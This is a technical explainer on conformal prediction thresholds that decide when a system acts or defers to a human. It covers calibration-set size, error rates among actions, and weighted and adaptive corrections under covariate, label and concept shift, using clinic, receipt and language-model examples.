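# Recalibrating uncertainty thresholds under distribution shift with weighted and adaptive conformal methods

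## How a conformal threshold decides when to act and when to defer

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a predictive model's single answer with a prediction set, a list of candidate answers, and bounds how often that list omits the true one. The bound holds for any model, however inaccurate. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed the method from the late 1990s onwards.

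A machine that works alongside people can use prediction sets to follow a simple rule. It acts when the set holds exactly one answer and defers to a human or some fallback when the set holds several. The idea of letting a classifier refuse is much older than conformal prediction, and Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 1957 paper in *Classification with Reject Option*. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built the rule into a robot in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model generates a few possible next steps, each with a confidence. If only one step passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If steps for both bowls pass, it asks which bowl the person meant.

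### From scores to a threshold

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out in textbook form. It starts with a trained model and calibration data, which are n labelled cases not used in training. The user picks a target error rate, alpha. An alpha of 0.1 means accepting that the prediction set misses the true answer in one case out of ten. The procedure then has four steps.

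1. Choose a score, a number for how badly a candidate answer fits what the model predicts. The robot's score is one minus the model's confidence, so a step with confidence 0.9 has a score of 0.1.
2. Compute the score of the true answer in every calibration case.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − alpha)(n + 1), rounded up. This score is the threshold. With 100 cases and an alpha of 0.1 the sum is 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st score.
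4. For a new case, score every candidate answer and admit to the prediction set all those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 91st score is 0.7. The set then includes every step to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 0.3. If the confidences for the two bowls are 0.55 and 0.40, the set includes both, and the robot asks. If they are 0.85 and 0.10, the set includes only the first, and the robot acts.

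Infinite thresholds and empty sets need their own rules. With fewer than nine calibration cases and an alpha of 0.1, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list. The threshold is then infinite, and every case gets a full set, which carries no information because it contains every possible answer. A set is empty when no candidate fits well enough. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply the act-or-defer rule to a panel of three language models debating exam questions, and they send empty sets to full manual review.

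The error bound still holds when the model is poor, but the prediction sets are so large that the system defers all the time and is no longer useful. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, with an alpha of 0.05 and ten options per question, the average set after the last round of debate contained 1.01 answers in mathematics and 6.91 in law.

### Why the error rate stays at or below alpha

The bound follows from a counting argument and the assumption that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

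Adding the new case to the 100 calibration cases gives 101 scores for 101 true answers, though the last score is not yet known. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the 101 places in the ranking (ignoring ties, which can only lower the chance of error). The system makes an error exactly when the new true answer scores above the threshold, which requires its score to exceed at least 91 of the calibration scores. That happens only in places 92 to 101, so the chance of error is 10 in 101, or 9.9%, just under the 10% that the user accepted. The same argument works for any n and any alpha, and without ties the coverage (the chance of no error) exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1).

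This argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds however accurate the model is and whatever its confidences mean. It does require the new case to be interchangeable with the old ones. If the new case comes from a different distribution, there is no longer any reason to expect its score to be as likely to rank 101st as 50th.

When a robot takes several steps in a row, each step changes what it sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case, because whole tasks can still be exchangeable. They score each task by the model's lowest confidence in the correct step across its steps.

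### How many calibration labels the threshold needs

The 9.9% figure is an average over the random draw of both the new case and the calibration cases. Statisticians call this averaged property marginal coverage. But someone who deploys a system usually keeps using one calibration set, so they care about training-conditional coverage, the share of future cases without error given that set. If the calibration cases happened to be easy, the threshold will be too low for as long as the system runs.

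*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the spread exactly. When the cases are independent draws from one distribution (mere exchangeability is not enough here) and the scores have no ties, training-conditional coverage follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is 1 − alpha and its variance is alpha(1 − alpha)/(n + 2), give or take the rounding in step 3. The model has dropped out of the formula altogether. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) uses this fact to derive the smallest calibration set that will do for a given purpose. For an alpha of 0.1 the formula gives these values:

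| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84% to 96% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 89.4% to 90.6% |

With 100 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, about 15% of calibration sets result in actual coverage of 87% or less. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) concludes that the marginal bound is a guide to the coverage a user will actually get with 1,000 cases, but not with 100. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also gives the usual advice that 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes.

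That advice fits an alpha of 0.1 better than it fits strict targets. At an alpha of 0.01, 1,000 cases give a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, about a third of the 1% target error rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the target takes roughly 10,000 labeled cases.

A user who cannot collect more labels can be more certain of meeting a target error rate by computing the threshold for a stricter alpha than the target. Ren and colleagues do this with 400 calibration scenarios, choosing the stricter alpha so that the bound holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. To be that sure of an error rate of at most 10%, they have to aim for between 6% and 7%. The stricter alpha leads to larger prediction sets and more questions to the human.

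### Errors per case and errors per action

All of these rates count errors over every case, including those the system defers. The person affected by an automated action cares instead about how often the system is wrong when it acts.

With an alpha of 0.1, a system might act on 200 of 1,000 cases and defer on the rest. Its bound allows 100 errors across the 1,000 cases. If all 100 occur in the 200 cases it acts on, half of its actions are wrong even though the bound holds.

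When there are only two possible answers, every error must fall on a one-answer set or an empty one, because a set that holds both answers can't miss the true one. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the error rate per action is therefore alpha minus the share of empty sets, all divided by the share of one-answer sets. If alpha is 0.1, no sets are empty, and the system acts on 20% of cases, half of its actions are wrong (0.1/0.2). They prove the formula for a system that learns the true answer after each case and recalibrates before the next. A fixed split conformal threshold needs a further allowance for random variation in the calibration sample, which earlier papers had left out.

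With more than two possible answers, larger sets can also miss the true one, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the error rate among actions. Results from Wang and colleagues show that the actual rate can be far below this bound. On LogiQA, a logic test with four options per question, with an alpha of 0.05 and before any debate, the sets missed the true answer in 4.8% of all cases. The system would have acted on 14.6% of cases, and 9% of those actions would have been wrong, which is nearly twice the nominal rate but well below the bound of 33%. In mathematics, the sets missed the true answer in 5.5% of all cases, but in only 3.6% of the three quarters on which the system would have acted. Coverage alone doesn't determine whether the error rate among actions will be higher or lower than the rate over all cases, so anyone who relies on the actions has to measure their error rate separately.

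A second problem is that about 3.5 of the 4.8 points of error on LogiQA are in deferred cases, where a human would receive a shortlist without the right answer. The guarantee for the robot assumes that the human notices this and halts the operation. It would not hold if a tired reviewer picked the best option on the list instead.

A plain confidence cut-off catches mistakes about as well as a conformal threshold. Wang and colleagues looked at 586 questions on which their three models agreed on a wrong answer at the end of a debate. The conformal sets flagged 81.9% of them for a human, and a rule of acting only above 95% confidence flagged 79.4%. The plain rule raised fewer false alarms, stopping 26.8% of the unanimous correct answers, compared with 31.9% for the conformal sets. The conformal threshold adds the bound on coverage and a list of the answers it has not ruled out.

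Several variants target the error rate per action more directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one for cases selected by a rule that treats all cases alike, such as "the model's confidence exceeds 0.8". It sets the threshold using only calibration cases that pass the same rule, and coverage holds among the selected cases. If one case in five passes, only 200 of 1,000 labeled calibration cases can be used. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead presents a score that yields more one-answer sets at the same coverage. This lowers the upper bound on errors per action because the same number of errors is spread over more actions.

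Free text is harder because there is no list of candidate answers to score. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a version of conformal abstention that drops the prediction set and applies the threshold to a measure of the model's uncertainty about its own reply. This controls the share of questions the model answers. They also claim a guaranteed minimum for the share of answers that are correct, but their derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration data as its true accuracy, so with a small calibration set that minimum is an estimate.

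Conformal risk control bounds the average of some loss other than a missed answer. Xu and colleagues report that earlier work used it to bound the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. This chance is measured over all questions, including those the model doesn't answer, so if the model answers a fifth of them, a 2% bound allows one answer in ten to be wrong.

### Changes that break exchangeability

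Every bound so far needs new cases that resemble the calibration cases, and deployments drift away from their calibration data in different ways.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the relation between input and true answer stays the same. Suppose a clinic computes the threshold for its triage system from mostly young patients, then opens a branch beside a retirement home. The same symptoms at the same age are as likely as before to indicate a given condition, but the system now receives far more older patients, whose cases are harder for it to triage.

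Under label shift, the frequency of each true answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. For example, flu is rare in summer and common in January, but January's flu patients look much like summer's.

Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and their correct answers. For example, after a company rewrites its travel policy, its expenses system should refuse the kind of taxi receipt it rightly approved last month.

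Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, define model shift as a change in scores caused by the settings under which a model runs. The tasks stay the same, but an operator might store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, or alter the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The threshold is still based on the scores from before the change.

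A shift affects the error rate only by changing the scores of the true answers, because the ranking argument uses only those scores. If they rise, the error rate exceeds alpha. If they fall, the bound still holds, but the system often defers more than it needs to.

An operator can detect a change in the mix of inputs without new labels, and can then correct the threshold by weighting each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common such an input is in deployment than in the calibration data. Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, so detecting it requires new outcomes. Methods that adjust the threshold after each outcome aim for long-run coverage, the share of cases without error averaged over the whole deployment, rather than a bound on the chance of error in the next case.

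## Reweighting old calibration data when the mix of inputs changes

The clinic that opened a branch beside a retirement home can still use its old calibration data. The records contain some older patients but too few, so weighted conformal prediction gives each of them more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* and proved that it keeps the error rate at or below alpha if the user knows the likelihood ratio and only the mix of inputs has changed.

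### The weighted threshold

If patients over 70 make up 10% of the calibration cases and 40% of the patients at the new branch, their likelihood ratio is 4 (0.4/0.1), and everyone else's is about 0.67 (0.6/0.9). We write w(x) for the ratio of an input x.

The ordinary threshold gives the n calibration cases and the new case an equal share of 1/(n + 1) each. The weighted threshold gives calibration case i the share

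pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new case gets w(x) divided by the same sum. Nobody knows its true answer yet, and hence its score, so the method places this share at infinity, above every calibration score. The threshold is the lowest calibration score at which the running total of shares, counted from the bottom, reaches 1 − alpha. Multiplying every ratio by the same number changes nothing, so the user only needs the ratios relative to one another.

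With nine calibration cases scored 1 to 9 and an alpha of 0.2, the ordinary threshold is the score at position 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 8. If the six cases with scores 1 to 6 each have weight 1, and the three with scores 7 to 9 and the new case each have weight 4, the weights add up to 6 + 12 + 4 = 22.

| Score | Weight | Running total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1 each | 6 | 27% |
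| 7 | 4 | 10 | 45% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 64% |
| 9 | 4 | 18 | 82% |
| Infinity (new case) | 4 | 22 | 100% |

The running share first reaches 80% at score 9, so the threshold moves from 8 to 9 and the system admits more answers. The threshold also depends on the new case's weight, which is part of the total. If that weight were above 4.5, the nine calibration cases would hold less than 80% of the total, and the new case's prediction set would include every possible answer.

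Leaving out the share at infinity makes the threshold too low. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with ten equally weighted calibration cases and a coverage target of 90%. Without that share, the threshold is the ninth score and coverage is 9/11, or 82%. The shortfall shrinks as the calibration set grows.

### Why the bound survives

In the ordinary proof, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Tibshirani and colleagues replace these equal probabilities with unequal ones that the user can calculate.

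Suppose someone shuffles the nine calibration files together with the new one and removes the dates. If the cases were exchangeable, each file would have a one in ten chance of being the new one. Under covariate shift, the chance is proportional to the file's likelihood ratio, because the new case came from the deployment mix and the others from the calibration mix. In the example, a file with weight 4 has an 18% chance (4/22), and a file with weight 1 has about a 5% chance. The threshold is the 80% point of the list of scores weighted by these chances, so for any set of ten files, the new score lies above it at most 20% of the time.

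The calculation includes the new score in the list, while the actual method replaces it with infinity. This doesn't affect whether there is an error, because raising a score that is already above the cut-off doesn't change the cut-off.

Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. It holds when the joint density of the cases has the form

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

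where each z is an input with its true answer and g stays the same when the cases are reordered. With every weight function equal to 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Under covariate shift the calibration cases have weight functions equal to 1, and the new case has the likelihood ratio. The ratio strictly compares inputs *and* answers, but if the answers depend on the inputs in the same way before and after, that part cancels and the inputs alone are enough.

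The proof also assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in deployment had some chance of entering the calibration data. If the clinic had never seen anyone over 70, no weighting of its past patients could make up for that.

With weighting, coverage can exceed 1 − alpha by more than the usual limit of 1/(n + 1), because a single heavily weighted case can make the threshold jump by a lot. Li (2026) shows in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* that using a random draw to decide which borderline answers enter the set gives coverage of exactly 1 − alpha when the ratio is known. This is an average over inputs and calibration sets, so coverage for the over-70s alone could be lower.

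### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from airfoils (wing sections), each with five inputs such as sound frequency and angle of attack. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. To create a shift, they resampled the test cases so that low frequencies and high values of a thickness measure became more common. They repeated this for 5,000 random splits, with a coverage target of 90%.

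| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True ratios | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated by random forests | 91.0% |

The shift nearly doubled the error rate, from 9.8% to 17.8%, and weighting removed the whole increase, even with estimated ratios.

The test conditions favored the method, though. There were only five input variables, the resampling could not change the relation between inputs and noise, and its formula matched the assumptions of logistic regression exactly. Random forests, which do not make those assumptions, produced more variable prediction intervals, some of them much longer. In about 2% of cases, the forest gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers kept its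 probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

### Fewer effective cases and a wider spread

Average coverage recovered in the experiment, but it varied more from split to split than it had without a shift. When a few cases carry much of the weight, the threshold depends mostly on them. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

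For the nine-score example, the effective size is 18²/(6 × 1 + 3 × 16) = 324/54 = 6, so the nine weighted cases are equivalent to about six equally weighted ones. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the formula by running the ordinary method on unshifted data with the calibration set reduced to the effective size. The spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

Pournaderi and Xiang (*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, 2024) found that weighting made unusually low and high coverage more common on four public datasets. They also derived the first bounds on how far coverage can fall for a single calibration set under covariate shift, but nobody can use these bounds to certify a particular threshold because they contain an unknown constant.

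*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) removes the constant and shows that the effective sample size can be too optimistic. In its running example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of deployment, which gives it a ratio of about 21. About ten of 20,000 calibration cases would belong to it. Nearly all the other weights are close to 1, so the effective size is roughly 16,700. That figure describes the spread of coverage correctly if weights and scores are unrelated. But if alpha is 0.05 and the subgroup's scores all fall in the highest 5%, the paper's variance formula implies the spread expected from only about 4,000 unweighted cases. The threshold then depends on where those ten scores fall.

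In Pournaderi's experiments, the heavily weighted cases were not the hard ones. They plausibly would be at the clinic, where older patients are both under-represented and harder to triage.

An operator who wants the bound to hold for most calibration sets can again compute the threshold for a stricter alpha, but this takes more labels than it does without a shift. Suppose the largest ratio is 4, the target error rate is 5%, and the operator wants to meet that target for 95% of calibration sets. One standard inequality then requires at least 9,600 labelled cases to give anything smaller than the full set. A sharper inequality, which takes account of the small alpha, requires 1,100. Some of the extra labels are unavoidable because, for any rule that sets a single threshold, some score distributions make coverage differ from its target by an amount that grows with the average squared ratio.

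The average squared ratio also determines how quickly coverage errors shrink as calibration data is added. In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi proves that they shrink at the usual rate, halving with every fourfold increase in data, if and only if this average is finite. The largest ratio does not affect the rate. If extreme ratios are common enough to make the average infinite, the errors shrink more slowly. For example, with a tail index of 1.5, halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

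### Estimating the ratio

Operators usually have to estimate the ratio, which requires inputs from deployment but not their labels. The standard method is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs, marked 0, from deployment inputs, marked 1. The classifier outputs the probability p that an input comes from deployment, and the input's weight is the odds, p/(1 − p). If the classifier gives an 80-year-old patient a probability of 0.8 and a 30-year-old 0.5, their weights are 4 and 1. The odds also depend on how many inputs of each kind were used in training, but this factor is the same for every input, so it cancels when the weights are normalized.

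The odds rise steeply as the probability nears 1. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, while 0.99 gives 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) therefore warns that classifier weights become unstable when the calibration and deployment inputs overlap little. Estimating the two densities separately works badly with many input variables. The paper instead uses kernel mean matching, which seeks weights that make the calibration inputs match the deployment inputs on a large collection of averages.

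Weighting is much easier if the operator knows that only one variable has changed its distribution and that everything else depends on it as before. The ratio for that variable is then enough, and no classifier is needed. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that withholds its patients' sex for privacy but discloses the share of women. If that share is 60% at the hospital and 40% in the calibration data, women get a weight of 1.5 and men get 0.67.

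Another way to limit large weights is to cap them. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, learn the capped ratio directly and lower the target error rate to account for what the cap removes. In the subgroup example, a cap of 5 reduces the largest weight, 21, to about a quarter of its size. That weight applies to 0.05% of calibration cases, so cutting it by 16 lowers the average weight by 0.008. An operator with an alpha of 5% would therefore aim for 4.2%, before any allowance for sampling error.

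### How a wrong ratio affects coverage

The error bound is approximate when the ratio is estimated. Barber and Tibshirani (2025) show in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* that coverage falls by at most half the average absolute difference between the estimated and true weights, when both are scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution.

Suppose a third of the clinic's calibration patients are old, and two thirds of the patients at the new branch are. The true weights are 2 for old patients and 0.5 for young ones. A classifier that slightly underestimates the shift might give 1.8 and 0.6, as if 60% of the branch's patients were old. The true and estimated weights differ by 0.133 on average across the calibration patients, and coverage can fall by at most half that, or 6.7 percentage points. This equals the gap between the true share of old patients at the branch,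 66.7%, and the estimated 60%.

The actual loss is usually much smaller. If the threshold misses the right answer for 14% of old patients and 4% of young ones, a clinic that expects 60% of its patients to be old expects an error rate of 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 4% = 10%. If two thirds are old, the error rate is 10.7%. Misjudging the mix adds only 0.7 points because the two groups' error rates differ by only ten points. If the groups had equal error rates, misjudging the mix would not change the overall rate.

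*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) proves a general version of this calculation. Under pure covariate shift, the extra error is at most the weight error multiplied by a measure of how much the error rate varies between inputs, plus an allowance for the limited calibration sample. Either accurate weights or a score that behaves evenly across inputs can therefore keep this product small. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) had already found a similar result for estimating treatment effects, where coverage approximately holds if either the weights or the model's estimated range of outcomes is accurate.

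An operator can check weights before relying on them. If the weights are right, the weighted average age in the calibration data should match the average age at the new branch, and the same should hold for other features. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) turns this comparison into a formal test that runs as new inputs arrive and confirms a proposed set of weights before the operator uses them to set the threshold. The test can only confirm agreement on the features the operator chose to compare.

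Reusing the calibration inputs to train the classifier complicates the theory, since the weights then depend on the cases they weight. Lou and Luo's bound does not cover this reuse, and their experiments use separate inputs. Pournaderi's large-sample results allow it. For ratio models with a fixed number of parameters, reusing the inputs can even make coverage vary less than it would with the true ratios. Measuring that variation by resampling the data requires re-estimating the weights each time, because holding them fixed gives the wrong answer.

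### Weighting prompts for language models

Text has too many dimensions for us to estimate directly how common a given prompt is. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings near each other. It then trains a classifier to separate the embeddings of calibration prompts from those of a batch of unlabelled deployment prompts, and uses the classifier's odds as weights.

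With so many dimensions, a new prompt's own weight can still be far larger than all the calibration weights, which leads to a prediction set that includes every possible answer. The researchers therefore replace it with the largest weight in the calibration data. The whole batch then shares one threshold, and the share of weight placed at infinity depends on the effective sample size. At an effective size of 100, that share is between 1% and about 9%. With an alpha of 0.1, the upper end would use up nearly all of the permitted error.

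They tested the method on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, divided into 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 open models and a coverage target of 90%. The models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are far weaker than current ones. With the ordinary threshold, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. Weighting raised every model's median coverage and made severe shortfalls much rarer, but it also made the prediction sets modestly larger. Coverage rose mostly where the ordinary threshold had failed and barely changed where it was already adequate, so the method does more than enlarge every set.

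Some pairs still fell short, and the guarantee is weaker than the one for known ratios. Because the method replaces the new prompt's weight, it guarantees only that coverage is at least 1 − alpha minus a penalty. The penalty is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar scores, but this may not hold between distant subjects. A classifier can find the mathematics questions that look most like law questions, but the two may not be equally difficult for a model. The operator can't calculate the penalty without labelled answers from the new subject. The experiments compare the method only with the ordinary threshold, so they don't show whether it beats other corrections for shift.

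### When the answers change

Under label shift, the weight of each calibration case depends on its label. If flu accounts for 2% of calibration cases and 20% of January cases, each flu case in the calibration data gets a weight of 10 and every other case gets about 0.82. The new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the system computes a separate threshold for each candidate diagnosis, counting the patient as an extra case with that diagnosis's weight and an infinite score.

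January's true diagnoses are also unknown when the clinic needs the ratios. The clinic can estimate the ratios from how often the model predicts each diagnosis, corrected for how often it confuses one diagnosis with another. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, found that coverage stayed close to its target with the true weights and was slightly worse with weights estimated this way. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) accounts for the estimation error by using a region of plausible weights, which gives a finite-sample coverage guarantee without needing the true weights.

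Covariate-shift weighting fails under concept shift. After the company in the earlier example rewrites its travel policy, employees may submit the same mix of receipts as before. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so the weighted threshold equals the old one. If the new policy reverses the right decision on 5% of receipts, the error rate can rise by up to five percentage points. Lou and Luo's bound has a separate term for such changes, and even perfect weights do not reduce that term.

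Concept shift can also accompany a visible change in the inputs. Many patients at the new branch may take an unrecorded drug that masks certain symptoms. Weighting can correct for the change in age mix, but the same recorded symptoms now point to different conditions. The threshold could therefore be wrong even if the weighted averages matched perfectly.

Weights can help with gradual concept shift if they favour recent labelled cases. Barber and Tibshirani describe a method where the user chooses fixed weights by judgement, for example reducing the weight by 1% for each step back in time. With a long history, this gives an effective sample size of about 199 cases. The coverage bound holds for any kind of change, but it subtracts a penalty for each old case. This penalty is the case's share of the weight times a measure of how much swapping it with the new case would alter the distribution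 of the data. Recent cases usually differ less from the new one, so favouring them tends to reduce the total penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how the relation between inputs and answers has changed, which the user does not know.

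## Full prediction sets as a signal to defer on unfamiliar inputs

Weighting can make a system defer on an input simply because the calibration data contain too few similar examples. If the new input's share of the weight is too large, the weighted threshold becomes infinite, the input gets a full prediction set, and the act-or-defer rule sends it to a human.

### When the threshold becomes infinite

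Write W for the sum of the calibration weights. The calibration cases then hold W/(W + w(x)) of the total weight, and the threshold is finite only if this fraction reaches 1 − alpha. So the threshold is infinite exactly when the new case's share exceeds alpha:

w(x) / (W + w(x)) > alpha, or equivalently w(x) > W × alpha/(1 − alpha).

In the nine-score example, the new case holds 18% of the weight, so the threshold is finite at an alpha of 0.2, but at 0.1 the same patient gets a full prediction set. The table gives the value of w(x) above which the set is full when the calibration weights average 1.

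| Calibration cases | Alpha 0.1 | Alpha 0.05 | Alpha 0.01 | Alpha 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | 5.3 | 1.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 53 | 10.1 | 1.001 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 526 | 101 | 10.01 |

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* presents these methods in terms of p-values, which lead to the same condition. A candidate answer's p-value is the share of weight on scores at least as high as its own, and the prediction set keeps every answer whose p-value exceeds alpha. The p-value always includes the new case's own share of the weight, so when that share alone exceeds alpha, the set keeps every candidate answer, even an absurd one.

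When every weight equals 1, the condition reduces to the minimum number of calibration cases the ordinary threshold needs, which is nine at an alpha of 0.1.

A finite threshold can also produce a full set if the model is so unsure that every answer passes, but an infinite threshold produces one however confident the model is. An infinite threshold is therefore useful for deferral, since models are often confident and wrong on inputs unlike those they have seen. Checking for an infinite threshold requires no label and can happen before the model runs.

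### Unfamiliar means more common than before

The likelihood ratio compares how common an input is in two populations, so it does not identify inputs that are rare in both. If a disorder affects one patient in 100,000 at both of the clinic's branches, its ratio is 1. The weighted threshold therefore treats a patient with the disorder as an ordinary case, even though a calibration set of 1,000 patients almost certainly contains no one who has it.

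The signal also weakens as the calibration set grows, because the new case's weight is compared with the total weight of *all* calibration cases, including those that look nothing like it. In Pournaderi's running example, members of the subgroup have a ratio of about 21. At an alpha of 0.05, they get full sets if there are 400 calibration cases and none belongs to the subgroup. With 1,000 cases, a full set requires a ratio of about 52, so the system may act on members of the subgroup instead of deferring. Yet the subgroup makes up only 0.05% of the calibration population, so there is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 cases belongs to it.

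This doesn't violate the error bound. The subgroup makes up only 1% of deployment, so even if the system were wrong about every member, that would add one percentage point to the overall error rate, and the bound permits five. The full set protects the average error rate, and it appears only when a single case has enough weight to push that average past the bound. An operator who wants a human to see every new kind of input needs a separate rule, such as an alarm for out-of-range inputs.

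### Inputs that the calibration data could never contain

Suppose the clinic calibrated its system only on adults, and 5% of the patients at the new branch are children. The likelihood ratio for children would be 5% divided by zero. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming overlap, formally called absolute continuity, and Li likewise assumes that the ratio is finite everywhere. An input that occurs in calibration but never in deployment has a ratio of zero, which causes no problem.

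If the clinic knows which patients fall outside the calibration distribution, it can treat the children's ratio as infinite and give them full sets. A full set always contains the true answer, and the theorem still applies to the adults if the clinic calculates their ratios separately. The overall error rate is then at most 95% of alpha.

A finite sample can't show whether a missing group was impossible or just rare. A group that makes up 1% of the calibration population is missing from 37% of samples of 100.

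*KMM-CP* includes a version that excludes some deployment inputs. It gives each input in a batch a selection weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts these together with the calibration weights until the weighted deployment inputs match the weighted calibration cases. Inputs without similar calibration cases tend to get selection weights near 0. The method drops them and recomputes the calibration weights for the rest, and its coverage guarantee applies only to the inputs it keeps.

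The operator has to set a minimum share of inputs to keep. If that minimum is 80% and the calibration data resemble only 60% of deployment inputs, the method must keep some inputs for which it has no comparable calibration cases.

### Wrong answers and needless deferrals

A familiar input whose correct answer has changed triggers no signal. For example, a taxi receipt that the company's new travel policy rules out still has a ratio of about 1, so the system approves it as before, and a stricter cut-off wouldn't help.

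Harmless new inputs can also be deferred unnecessarily. Suppose a taxi firm redesigns its receipts. The model reads the new layout perfectly and the right decision is the same as before, but the layout was rare in the calibration data and now has a ratio of 30. With 100 calibration cases and an alpha of 0.1, every such receipt goes to a human. The model's accuracy on these receipts doesn't affect whether they are deferred, so a better model would not reduce the deferrals, but more calibration data would.

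### How a wrong or capped ratio hides a new input

Both examples assume that the ratio is known. An estimated ratio can be wrong on the very inputs the signal is meant to flag. Suppose the clinic trains a logistic regression on age to distinguish its old patients from those at the new branch. The branch's patients are older, so the estimated ratio rises with age. When the first six-year-old arrives, the classifier extrapolates in the wrong direction and gives the child one of the lowest weights, so the system treats the child as an especially familiar input.

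Overestimating an input's ratio causes needless deferrals. A flexible estimator tends to do this when the deployment sample contains many inputs of that kind and the calibration sample happens to contain none.

The weights also depend on how the input is represented. Backward conformal prediction usually fixes the size of the set and estimates its error rate, but under covariate shift it needs the same ratios. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that the ratio on raw inputs introduces no bias but is hard to estimate in high dimensions. A ratio based on the model's internal embedding or its sorted scores is easier to estimate but can be biased. With sorted scores, two inputs that produce the same confidences get the same weight, so a strange input looks familiar if the model is as confident on it as usual.

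Capping the weights, also called clipping, makes the threshold more stable but can remove the signal altogether. If no weight can exceed a cap B, no input can trigger an infinite threshold once the calibration weights add up to at least B(1 − alpha)/alpha. With a cap of 5 and an alpha of 0.05, that takes a total weight of 95, or roughly 100 calibration cases. The limits that Tibshirani and colleagues put on their classifier imply a cap of 99, which rules out infinite thresholds at an alpha of 0.1 once the weights add up to 891.

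Clipping the weights at a lower limit can also undo the correction, because calibration cases count equally again if their weights all sit at the limit. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found that the estimated weights all fell to the limit for three of four classifiers.

Some methods omit the new case's weight by design. Pournaderi's certified threshold is the same for every input and doesn't require the new input's ratio, so either every input gets a full set or none does. Full sets then mean that the operator has too few labels for the target, regardless of the input. The batch-wide threshold that Lin and colleagues use for language models can't be used to identify an unfamiliar prompt either.

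Wang and Goel also use a common threshold in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*. They tested it on iWildCam, a collection of 203,029 wildlife photographs of 182 species, with a coverage target of 80%. In each of 30 trials, they calibrated on photographs from 20 camera locations and tested on photographs from 20 new ones. The ordinary threshold fell well short of the target. Weighted thresholds met it on average with or without a cap on the weights, but coverage varied least across trials with a cap. Caps of 40 and 80 were too loose and led to significant undercoverage.

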